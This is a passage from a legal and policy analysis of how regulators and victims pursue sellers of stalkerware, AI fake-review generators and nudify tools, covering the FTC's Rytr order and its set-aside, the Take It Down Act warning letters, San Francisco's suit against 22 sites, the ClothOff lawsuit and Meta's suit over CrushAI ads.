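Victims can sometimes sue without waiting for a prosecutor. Fortune (2016) describes a case against the maker of WebWatcher, which an Ohio man had installed on his home computer to track his wife. The software captured messages from Javier Luis, a Florida man who had been talking to her in a chatroom. Luis had never dealt with the company, but he sued it under federal and state wiretap laws. An appeals court reviewed the dismissal of his suit and held only that his allegations were sufficient for it to continue. Fortune incorrectly reported that the court found the maker had violated those laws. A private claim like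 this still depends on the victim finding out about the interception.

### Selling spyware as parental or employee monitoring

A seller can try to avoid clause (c)(ii) by describing the same software as a way to supervise children or staff. pcTattletale did this, and Malwarebytes reports that other stalkerware sellers do too. Cluley points out that pcTattletale's website called the product "employee and child monitoring software" while boasting that it was "100% Undetectable". In *Weekly Update 411*, security researcher Hunt describes similarly mixed marketing by the spyware company Spytech. A page that presented its software as a way to catch cheating spouses also told customers to "get consent first", and the testimonials included several from people who had used it on their spouses.

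These examples show that respectable labels are common and that sellers use them alongside more revealing ones, but not that companies adopted the respectable labels because of the StealthGenie case. Although the law gives sellers a reason to change their advertising after a prosecution and keep selling the same product, there is little evidence of a particular seller doing so.

A new label would not remove all the legal risk. If an app's design still makes it primarily useful for secret interception, selling it violates clause (b) and advertising it violates clause (c)(i), even if the ad shows a worried parent. Promising that the app is undetectable could also count as promoting secret interception under clause (c)(ii). Cindy Southworth of the National Network to End Domestic Violence objected mainly to StealthGenie's secrecy, saying that "running in surreptitious mode is what makes it so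 foul", according to the ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted*. Sellers can easily change their marketing, but redesigning the app to notify the person being monitored would make it much less useful to stalkers.

The Federal Trade Commission has used civil consumer law against companies in this market, including some that advertised more carefully. In 2019 it brought a case against Retina-X Studios, which sold three apps for monitoring the phones of children or employees. The agency alleged that selling the apps without doing anything to make sure buyers used them for those purposes was an unfair practice. The advertised purpose did not protect the company, because the case focused on how the apps worked and the lack of checks on buyers. The settlement barred Retina-X from selling such apps unless it took steps to ensure legitimate use.

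The FTC made a similar unfairness claim against SpyFone in 2021, alleging that its hidden software let stalkers track people without their knowledge. It also accused both SpyFone and Retina-X of deception, but over their promises to keep data secure, not for inviting customers to spy. The SpyFone order went further than the Retina-X order, banning the company and its chief executive from selling or advertising any surveillance app, whatever its stated purpose.

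## The Federal Trade Commission, Rytr and nudify websites

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a civil case against a seller without waiting for a prosecutor or for a victim who knows enough to sue. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a theory called means and instrumentalities, anyone who gives others the means to deceive consumers also breaks that law. The FTC used the theory against an AI writing service in 2024 and cancelled the resulting order a year later. When it turned to nudify sites in 2026, it relied on a new statute about removing images from websites.

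### The review writer

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant online. According to the FTC's September 2024 *Complaint* against the company, subscribers could choose among 43 "use cases", such as emails, story plots and search ads. From April 2021, one was "Testimonial & Review". The customer picked a language and a tone, typed a few words and got up to three finished reviews. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month, and Rytr's revenue in the year to May 2023 was $3.8 million.

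The FTC objected that the software made up the reviewer's experience. When a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr returned a review written as if by a thrilled owner whose dog now shed less and had a shinier coat. When another user entered "this roofing company near me" and a few words about an inspection, it returned a review written as if by a roofer who had used the company for over two years.

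Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 about packing and moving services, and another produced more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The FTC concluded that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning none or too little to matter. It brought one count of supplying the means and instrumentalities to deceive and one count of unfair practice.

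Rytr called its product a writing assistant and gave its review feature a plain name, and the FTC did not quote any advertisement in which the company invited customers to post fake reviews. StreamCast and pcTattletale had left evidence of what they wanted customers to do, but the FTC had to base its case against Rytr on the tool's design and usage records.

Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved, by a majority vote, a final order that banned the company from offering any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. Advertising therefore mattered more to the remedy than to the complaint. Rytr could still sell a general writing tool that drafted reviews on request, as long as it did not dedicate the tool to reviews or market it for them.

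### Why the Commission set the order aside

By December 2025 Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the complaint, was the FTC's chairman, and the only other commissioner was Mark Meador. Under the White House's AI Action Plan, the agency was to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued for keeping the order. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners concluded that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. They listed three situations in which courts and the FTC had accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory and found that Rytr fitted none of them.

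**Supplying deceptive marketing material.** A manufacturer can be liable if it gives retailers a misleading list price and they repeat it to shoppers, as happened in a 1963 case. The commissioners wrote that Rytr had created no deceptive material and that, at most, its customers might have used the tool to do so. This treats the software's output as the customer's work, which is debatable. The customer who typed "dog shampoo" did not supply the claim about a shinier coat, and the FTC had alleged that Rytr itself "created false and deceptive written content". The same disagreement over who creates AI output arises under Section 230. The commissioners' point about the evidence was stronger, because the complaint did not identify any published false review.

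**Supplying an inherently deceptive product.** For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punch boards and push cards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. The commissioners considered Rytr different because a customer could use it to draft an honest review and then edit it. They added that the complaint "itself acknowledges" this use, but the paragraph they cited does not. It describes software that writes "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". Later in the complaint, the FTC denied that the feature had any real legitimate use. The point about drafts comes from Ferguson's 2024 dissent. It is plausible, but neither side produced evidence of how many customers used Rytr that way.

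**Supplying a product with knowledge of the misuse.** A supplier can also be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to violate Section 5. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that misled people about who made its clocks. An appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing. The commissioners accepted that Rytr's usage records came closest to meeting the knowledge requirement. But the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known what customers did with the reviews, or even that customers had posted them.

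The knowledge question was the closest of the three. An honest customer would be unlikely to need 83,000 reviews of moving companies, and "reason to know" is a lower standard than actual knowledge. If the FTC had traced some of those reviews to a website and shown that Rytr had looked at its heavy users, the complaint would have been much harder to dismiss.

The unfairness count failed for related reasons. Ferguson and Meador found no facts in the complaint to show that the tool had caused consumers substantial injury or was likely to. They also found no "empirical or even qualitative evidence" that the service lacked legitimate uses, in a passage quoted in the law firm Fox Rothschild's note *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). As evidence of a benefit, they pointed to the FTC's own description of how fast the tool produced convincing reviews,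 though that speed helps dishonest reviewers at least as much as honest ones.

They did not dispute that shoppers would struggle to recognise the fakes. They also did not object that the injured shoppers were not Rytr's customers, which leaves room for unfairness claims on behalf of people who never dealt with the seller.

### The argument over Rytr's honest uses

The best argument for the original complaint is that a review is supposed to describe a customer's experience, and Rytr did not require users to enter anything about theirs, as the advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out in a comment to the FTC. When they entered nothing, the tool had to invent an experience, and an honest customer would then need to replace most of what made the text a review. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that, because of this design, misleading and fraudulent reviews were overwhelmingly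 the most likely use.

This argument depends on judging the feature separately from the rest of the product. Rytr's poems and job descriptions were harmless, and the FTC did not challenge them. The court in the NVIDIA lawsuit also judged the scripts in the company's toolkit separately. In the set-aside order, Ferguson and Meador instead referred repeatedly to the uses of the "Rytr platform", which made lawful uses easier to find.

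Ferguson (2024) makes the fullest case against the complaint in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. Ferguson agreed that the FTC may prohibit a product with no reasonable use except to help someone deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. He wrote that he "might agree" with filing the complaint if Rytr's tool were such a product, but he thought the FTC had asserted this without evidence. Without such evidence, he argued, the theory would cover pencils, billboards and Microsoft Word, since people can use all of them to produce a false advertisement.

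Ferguson traced the theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), in which a company sold clothing that it had itself falsely labeled as wool. The retailers knew the truth, but shoppers did not, and the Supreme Court held the company responsible for furnishing the means of the fraud. Ferguson argued that when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC must at least show that the supplier knew or had reason to know of the misuse. He noted that the agency had recently added such a requirement to a proposed rule on impersonation.

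He also drew on the Supreme Court's Betamax and *Grokster* decisions, which he read as protecting a product with lawful uses unless its seller set out to promote infringement. He called this one of the "principles recognized in every part of the law", a phrase from *Grokster*.

*Grokster* supports Ferguson's general point but not quite the standard he proposed. The Court based that decision on the companies' purpose, which is harder to prove than knowledge, and since its 2026 ruling for Cox Communications, knowledge alone is not enough in copyright law. A seller could therefore be liable under Ferguson's reading of consumer law where a copyright owner would lose. Capability advertising would still be important evidence under his standard. If Rytr had advertised "hundreds of five-star reviews from customers you never had", the FTC would have had the evidence of knowledge that its complaint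 lacked.

Ferguson had two further objections, which do not depend on this record. He thought it premature to regulate a technology that neither its critics nor its supporters understood. He also thought that holding a company liable for software that helps people write raised First Amendment concerns. The free-speech objection carries weight when a case rests only on what software might write, but it is weaker when the seller openly offers help with fraud.

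Ferguson had the better legal argument on the complaint as written, mainly because the FTC could not point to a single deceived shopper or published review. He was less convincing when he called the tool's usefulness to honest reviewers "obvious", since he offered no more evidence for this than the FTC offered against it. The case began with a settlement and ended with an unopposed order. No court ruled on the dispute, so a future Commission could take the 2024 view again.

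### Cox Media Group and its borrowed sales pitch

Ferguson and Meador used the means-and-instrumentalities theory themselves in May 2026. Cox Media Group, a radio and television broadcaster, had sold small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. It supposedly used AI to listen to conversations near smart devices, so that a local firm could advertise to people who had just mentioned its products or services. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) quotes one pitch: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely."

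The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone. It said the sellers bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and that many of the people on the lists lived nowhere near the advertiser.

Much of the pitch came from two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift, the firm supplied marketing copy, suggested that Cox Media Group ask its customers, "Where do you want us to listen?", and ghost-wrote replies to customers who doubted that the service was real or lawful. The FTC charged both firms with making false claims themselves and, in a second count, with giving Cox Media Group the means and instrumentalities to deceive its customers.

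This is the traditional use of the theory, in which one company writes a false claim and another repeats it to buyers. Cox Media Group said that its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials, and without the second count the vendor might have replied that it was not the one talking to those customers. Cox Media Group agreed to pay $880,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and the two firms agreed to pay $25,000 each. The FTC planned to use the money for refunds and made the settlements final in August 2026.

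Active Listening's sellers offered to eavesdrop on strangers, but the refunds go to the businesses that paid for the service and did not receive it. The FTC said that if the service had worked, collecting people's voice data without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5. It did not have to prove this, because the service was fake. The settlements confirm that the current Commission will pursue a company for writing deceptive sales material, but they give little indication of how it would treat a tool that works as advertised.

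### Could the FTC use the same theories against a nudify tool?

If a nudify site's home page promises to undress "any girl" from a single photograph, that advertising would be strong evidence that the seller knew how customers would use the tool, which the FTC could not prove about Rytr. Means and instrumentalities would still be an awkward theory, because it requires the customer to use the tool to commit a deceptive or unfair practice in commerce, and a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is usually not acting in commerce.

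The rule on deceptive marketing material helps least, because the site's slogan is addressed to the buyer and is mostly true. If the operator gave affiliates a script with a false claim, for instance that the site checks for consent, the FTC could bring a count like the one against MindSift. But that case would concern a lie told to customers, and the operator could fix the problem by deleting the claim.

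The rule on inherently deceptive products is more promising, at least as Ferguson described it. He applied it to products whose only reasonable use is to facilitate an "unfair or deceptive" practice, so the customer need not deceive anyone. The FTC could present the advertising as evidence that the innocent uses were an afterthought. The operator would point to consensual uses. The set-aside order supports that answer, since Ferguson and Meador wrote that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use that benefits consumers. They did not discuss how common the legitimate use has to be.

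The advertisement would matter most as evidence of the operator's knowledge. An operator that tells customers to upload a photograph of an ex-girlfriend has reason to know that many will. Some of those customers may run businesses, such as sites that charge for fake nudes of actresses. In 2018 the FTC alleged that Emp Media had broken the FTC Act by disclosing people's intimate images without their consent, which gives some basis for treating commercial publication as a violation. The theory could then make a nudify site liable for supplying these businesses, but not for supplying the private users who probably do most of the harm.

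An unfairness claim avoids this difficulty because it concerns the operator's own conduct. The operator is clearly in commerce, and the practice is selling nude images of people without checking whether they agreed. A woman cannot reasonably avoid the injury if she has never heard of the site. The advertising would help show that the injury is likely and that the operator was not counting on benign uses. The FTC made a comparable claim against the stalkerware companies Retina-X and SpyFone, whose products also put people at risk who had not bought them.

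The set-aside order does not rule out such a case. But Ferguson and Meador wrote that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", and a nudify operator would certainly quote them. To answer that argument, the FTC would need the kind of facts it left out of the Rytr complaint, such as identified victims, images that customers had made and an estimate of how many customers had permission.

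### The letters of 20 May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it had sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The letters are based on the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated images, without their consent. It also requires certain websites and apps, which it calls covered platforms, to let people request the removal of such images. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

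Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which the FTC began enforcing the day before it sent the letters. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline.

In the template for the letters to nudify companies, the FTC (2026) wrote that its staff had "reason to believe" that the recipient was a covered platform and had failed to comply because it lacked a process for requesting removal. The FTC did not object to the recipient's advertising or sale of the tool, but warned that other laws might apply. The recipient had 48 hours to contact the agency about its plans and faced civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

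Those penalties are one reason to prefer the Act to an ordinary unfairness case, in which the FTC usually cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation. The Act treats a breach of the removal duty as a violation of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek penalties if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was prohibited. A company that has received a warning letter will find it hard to claim that it did not know. The lack of a removal process is also easy to prove, because an investigator can visit the site and look for one.

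This approach is weak because a nudify site can comply and stay in business. It could add a removal form, answer requests within two days and go on selling fake nudes under the same slogan. The form would not help most of the people pictured. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a request must identify the image and include enough information for the platform to find it. A woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her and saved it to his phone does not know it exists, and the site may no longer have a copy to remove.

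### Is an image generator a "covered platform"?

The letters also depend on an uncertain reading of the Act. A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and meets one of two conditions:

- It "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", as a social network does.
- In the regular course of business, it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images.

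The FTC quoted both conditions in its template without saying which one the nudify companies met. A site that takes a customer's photograph and returns a nude to that customer is hardly a forum. A site with a public gallery where users post their results looks more like one, though sharing would still have to be its main purpose. *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, on the law firm blog Traverse Legal, advises AI companies to check whether they are covered if users can create, upload, store or distribute such images through their service. That advice is sensibly cautious, but a court would have to apply the statute's narrower wording.

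The condition about making images available is the better fit. A nudify site makes images available to the customers who order them, and does so as its regular business. In its guide for businesses, the FTC paraphrases the condition as covering a company that regularly "furnishes" intimate content shared without consent, which comes closer to describing a generator. A slogan about undressing ex-girlfriends could also help prove that the site's regular business is in images of people who have not consented, although the advertising itself would not be the violation.

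An operator could reply that "make available" appears in a list with publishing, curating and hosting, which all suggest showing content to other people. The removal duty supports this reading because it covers images published without the depicted person's consent, and delivering a file to one customer may not count as publishing. The Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court using the word's ordinary meaning might exclude an image sent to a single person, although at least one federal court has read publishing more broadly under a different provision.

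There is also some doubt about whether the removal duty covers fake images. The Act's criminal provisions deal separately with "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service gives arguments for both readings. The argument for including fakes seems stronger, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction and the FTC has consistently told businesses that AI-generated images count. If a court disagreed, the case against a site that makes only fakes would fail.

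The FTC has a good argument against a nudify site with a public gallery and a weaker one against a site that only delivers files to its customers.

### Enforcement since the letters

Federal prosecutors have been more active than the FTC, but the reported cases concern people who make or publish images. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum for publishing an image is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor, so his sentence must reflect several offences.

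*Indicator*, a publication about digital deception, had criticised the Act for this focus on distribution. Its article *The real problem with the Take It Down Act* argues that the Act offers no recourse against the services that make money by generating the images, and that teenagers will end up in court instead. With its warning letters, the FTC is trying to use the Act against those services anyway, but it does not appear to have followed the letters with a lawsuit. In late September 2026, the agency's consumer alert *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

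## Lawsuits against the sellers of nudify tools

The FTC has only sent warning letters to nudify companies, but others have sued them. San Francisco's city attorney is suing a group of operators on behalf of the public. A New Jersey teenager is suing over a fake nude of herself, and Meta has sued a seller that kept buying ads on Facebook and Instagram. The first two suits are over wrongs done to the people pictured, with advertising as evidence, while Meta's suit is over the advertising itself.

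### San Francisco's case against 22 sites

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites on 15 August 2024. People had visited those sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). Chiu told Mantzarlis that the idea came from two of his litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, who had read an article about girls depicted in fake nudes (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). He was surprised that nobody had taken action against the sites before.

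One explanation is that victims can rarely find out which site made an image. Chiu could sue without tracing an image to a site because he relied on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. A private person can sue under that law only after losing money or property, and most women shown in fake nudes have lost neither. A city attorney doesn't need to show such a loss.

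A practice is "unlawful" under section 17200 if it violates another law, so the City Attorney had to identify the laws the defendants allegedly violated. The first claim, against every defendant, cites three California statutes on intimate images and a federal statute that lets people sue over the disclosure of such images. The second claim covers only the operators whose sites allegedly accepted photographs of children. It cites 13 state and federal provisions on obscenity and child sexual abuse material. The city wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation and an order closing the sites.

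The first claim is open to challenge because the laws it cites mostly prohibit disclosing or distributing an image, and an operator could argue that returning a picture to the customer who ordered it is neither. The operator could make the same argument about the word "publish" in the Take It Down Act. This argument is weaker against the second claim because several of the laws on images of children also cover production and possession.

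The San Francisco City Attorney argues that most of the operators know what their sites are mainly for, and cites their advertising as evidence. For each of these operators, the complaint quotes the site's slogan, notes that the site claims to require consent, and alleges that it accepts any photograph without checking for consent. Briver, a New Mexico company with two sites, for example, told users to obtain consent while promising to "Nudify Anyone in Seconds".

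The advertising is weaker evidence against some of the other sellers. An Estonian company offered "highly-realistic AI nudes in a few clicks", and a site run from Spain invited visitors to "create your own AI porn". Neither slogan mentions real people who haven't consented. The Spanish site's operators later moved its undressing feature to a second site, which promised a view of "anyone fully naked". They assured existing customers that "everything's staying the same". Anyone who then read the first site's slogan would have taken the site for an ordinary AI pornography generator.

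The original complaint identified five operators only as "Does", the placeholder American courts use for unknown defendants. By March 2025 San Francisco had found more names and sites, and the City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) names ten defendants and covers 22 sites.

Briver settled first. On 30 May 2025 the court approved a permanent injunction that bars the company and its owners from running any site that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Briver also agreed to pay $100,000, equal to the maximum penalty for 40 violations, although its two sites had about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024. Because the parties agreed on the judgment, the court did not have to decide whether returning a fake nude to a customer breaks California law.

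Mantzarlis reports that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit. A second defendant, Richard Tang of Illinois, had settled. Chiu expected default judgments, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three companies: Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. The city was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu, who lives in China.

Many of the sites went offline well before any judgment. In its March 2025 complaint, the city described most of the 22 sites as apparently inaccessible. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits some domain registrars and registries with helping to take sites down during the investigation. In 2026 Chiu said that 11 of the sites in the original suit were offline, "at least in California". The qualifier matters because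 a site that blocks only Californian visitors can still operate elsewhere.

So far the case has led to closures and settlements, but the court has not issued a contested ruling on what the advertising proves. Chiu has asked others to do more, and his office has written to Apple and Google about nudify apps in their stores.

### What nudify sites advertise

Surveys suggest that the slogans San Francisco quoted are fairly typical, although the city had every reason to choose the most damaging ones. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 sites in July 2024. They had found 24 through lists from campaign groups and articles ranking the "top" nudify apps, but four had already disappeared.

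The researchers went through each site roughly as a customer would, recording its text, pictures, notices and prices. Two of them coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely, and one coded the rest. They thought uploading anyone's photograph would be unethical, so the study describes what the sites promised and not how well the tools worked. Those promises are the right thing to measure when judging a rule based on advertising.

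Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Fourteen mentioned only women or girls in their text, and nine offered to show the person in a sexual act. Half had terms of service that required the subject's consent, but only seven sites mentioned consent where an ordinary customer would see it. Gibson and colleagues found no site that tried to verify consent. If these sites are representative, about half of sellers cannot claim that they forbid misuse, and the rest don't enforce their rule.

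Images cost an average of 31 cents each at the cheapest paid tier. At that price, Briver's $100,000 penalty equals the revenue from about 320,000 images.

Much of the promotion comes from people other than the seller. Eight of the 20 sites ran affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms paid affiliates between 25 and 50 percent of the revenue from new customers. In its larger 2026 survey, ISD found a site that claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions. Another site had at least five coordinated accounts on X, which posted over 1,131 promotions in about three months. ISD also found YouTube videos offering promotional codes for nudify apps, and the ten busiest sites received 1.82 million visits from YouTube over a similar period.

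Customers also advertise in exchange for credits. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracks mentions of nudify apps in six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual content. One app dominated until October 2025, when it changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove credits. Promotional mentions then fell sharply, and most later mentions came from users complaining about lost credits. The timing suggests that much of the apparent word of mouth was paid promotion, though it doesn't prove that the new terms caused the drop.

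Freelancers advertise similar work on ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* examines 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell services, using a language model to extract what each seller offered. Some sellers offered to train a custom model to make explicit images. The paper reports that 82.8 percent of the listings included features that enable deepfakes and 87.6 percent broke Fiverr's rules. These figures don't show how many jobs involved someone who had not consented, since more than half the sellers aimed their work at OnlyFans, where performers sell images of themselves. Still, Fiverr could have found the violations by reading the listings, without inspecting any finished images.

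### The teenager who sued ClothOff

A victim who sues has to connect her injury to a particular seller. The New Jersey plaintiff can do this because she says she knows which tool her classmate used. According to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*, she posted photographs of herself on social media when she was 14, and a boy at her school used ClothOff to turn one into a fake nude that kept her face. The image spread through group chats.

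She first sued over the use of the tool, partly to find out what had happened and which images existed. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that getting this information was difficult because some of the claims were under federal child pornography laws, and people invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination. In October 2025, when she was 17, she sued the alleged operators of ClothOff in federal court. Vogt is a Florida trial lawyer who represented the wrestler Hulk Hogan against Gawker. His co-counsel, John Langford, works at Yale Law School's Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic.

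The defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands, and two siblings from Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run ClothOff. The suit also names Telegram as a nominal defendant because it hosted bots that gave access to the service, according to India Weekly. Plaintiffs include a nominal defendant mainly so that the court's order will be effective, without necessarily accusing it of wrongdoing. The plaintiff wants ClothOff to delete all its nonconsensual images and shut down.

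Her central complaint, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025), is that ClothOff offered a tool that could undress nearly anyone and lacked the safeguards needed to protect children and people who had not consented. Vogt told Indicator that existing law, including product liability, provides grounds for the case. Product liability makes a seller responsible for injuries caused by a defective product, often even when the injured person never bought it. In a typical design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the seller could reasonably have made the product safer. Here the safer design might include a filter that blocks photographs of children or a real check on consent.

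Unlike inducement, this theory doesn't require the plaintiff to prove that ClothOff wanted her classmate to break the law. Advertising is therefore less central, but it can still be evidence that the seller expected the misuse. The lawsuit includes a ClothOff advertisement that appeared on TikTok in November 2023, according to New Jersey 101.5. The theory's obvious difficulties are that American courts disagree about when software or an online service counts as a "product", and that ClothOff could blame the classmate who chose the photograph and made the nude.

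ClothOff has publicly defended itself by saying that it forbids and prevents misuse. It told Fox News that making child sexual abuse material with its service is "technically impossible" and that it blocks images of "non-consenting individuals". It also compared the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop.

The claim about consent is hard to believe. No one can tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the editing, and the San Francisco City Attorney alleges that ClothOff's site accepted any image and promised to "undress any photo". Adobe does not sell Photoshop with that promise. The claim about children is more plausible, at least for later versions. The City Attorney accused several operators of accepting photographs of minors but did not accuse ClothOff of this. A filter that the company added later would not be a defense to a lawsuit over an image from 2023, though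 it could show that a safer design had been possible.

The immediate obstacle is serving the defendants with the lawsuit, and TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that even finding them has been a challenge. By then, ClothOff was no longer in the two main app stores or on most social platforms, but it was still available on the web and through a Telegram bot.

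The two American lawsuits over ClothOff name different owners. San Francisco alleges, on information and belief, that ClothOff belongs to Sol Ecom, a Florida corporation with an address in a Los Angeles apartment. The New Jersey complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands. Both companies could have a role, since some nudify businesses use one company to collect money and another to provide the service. But if either plaintiff has sued the wrong company, a judgment against that company may not affect the site.

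A plaintiff who cannot find a foreign defendant's address may be able to serve the lawsuit electronically. Kalish and Madara's *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant* describes a patent case in the same New Jersey federal court. The judge first refused service by email and website because the plaintiff had not supplied enough facts, but allowed it after the plaintiff had tried diligently to confirm an address in China. The court requires that no treaty forbid the method, that it be reasonably likely to notify the defendant, and that the plaintiff have tried ordinary service in good faith. ClothOff answers questions from journalists, which should help show that an electronic message would reach it.

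The New Jersey court does not appear to have ruled on the claims against ClothOff yet. In another case, the plaintiffs could not even name the AI companies they were suing. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies over hundreds of fake images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

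### Meta and the ads for CrushAI

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, in Hong Kong. According to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*, it sued "to prevent them from advertising CrushAI apps on Meta platforms". Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded Meta's ad review and placed new ads after Meta removed the old ones.

Meta gave no count of its own, but journalists had documented the scale of the problem. 404 Media reported that CrushAI had bought thousands of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator, which had followed CrushAI for more than a year, also counted thousands of ads, along with dozens of web domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts. Indicator says its reporting led Meta to take down tens of thousands of ads.

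The ads returned because Joy Timeline could switch to another account or web address when Meta banned one. Many nudify ads also contained no nudity, or only a few nude frames within a longer video, so software trained to detect sexual images often missed them, even when the product's purpose was clear to customers.

Meta announced a new detector that would catch nudify ads even when they showed no nudity. It also began sharing web addresses with other technology companies in March 2025 and had shared more than 3,800 by the time it sued. But while preparing its article on the lawsuit, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify tools. Meta removed the ads after Indicator reported them.

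No outcome of the Hong Kong case appears to be public. Even if Meta achieved its stated aim in full, Joy Timeline could still sell CrushAI and advertise it elsewhere. Meta was defending its advertising rules, and the women in the pictures would benefit only if fewer people discovered the apps. That benefit could still be meaningful, since Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000 visits to the ten busiest nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026, according to ISD.

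Those visits also show that the lawsuit did not solve the problem of nudify ads. ISD and Graphika both found such ads on Meta's platforms after June 2025. A court order against one advertiser may deter others, but it doesn't help Meta recognise the next seller under a new name. Better ad review probably matters more, and Meta can improve it without going to court.

### Can a judgment reach a seller abroad?

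The usual objection to suing nudify companies is that those abroad can ignore an American court. Many have arranged their businesses in ways that make this easier. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites in its survey, with registrations in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered only in a single country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest sites was registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service were governed by Estonian law.

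San Francisco's results fit the objection fairly well. Both defendants that had settled by February 2026 had American addresses. The three companies facing default judgments were registered in Britain and Estonia, and the defendant the city could not serve lived in China. But an American address doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sol Ecom had one too, and Chiu did not list it among the defendants that had settled.

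When the case began, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told O'Brien and Hadero (2024), in *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake*, that Chiu faced "an uphill battle" but could win by default if the operators did not appear in court. The court could then issue orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors, and those orders might close the sites. The order that took StealthGenie's website offline worked in a similar way.

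Nudify sites are vulnerable to this approach because they share a small number of suppliers. ISD found that Cloudflare, which delivers websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites. The registrar Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. Both companies are American, so a US court can reach them far more easily than it can reach a seller in Minsk. San Francisco also asked the court to bind companies that handle logins. Gibson and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 sites they studied let customers sign in with a Google account.

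The legal power to give such orders is less certain than the reply suggests. Courts normally direct injunctions at the parties and those acting in concert with them, and a registrar that knew nothing about a site may be neither. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a California lawyer had won a default judgment over a former client's Yelp reviews, and the trial court ordered Yelp, which was not a party, to remove them. The California Supreme Court overturned the order against Yelp, and the lead opinion relied on Section 230. A web host could cite that decision, but a payment processor would have more trouble relying on it, because an order to stop handling money doesn't treat the processor as a publisher.

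A supplier may comply anyway. Registrars helped San Francisco before the city had any judgment, and a cautious company has more reason to act on a finding against the operator than on a complaint letter. A default judgment is still weaker evidence than a verdict, because nobody has contested the facts.

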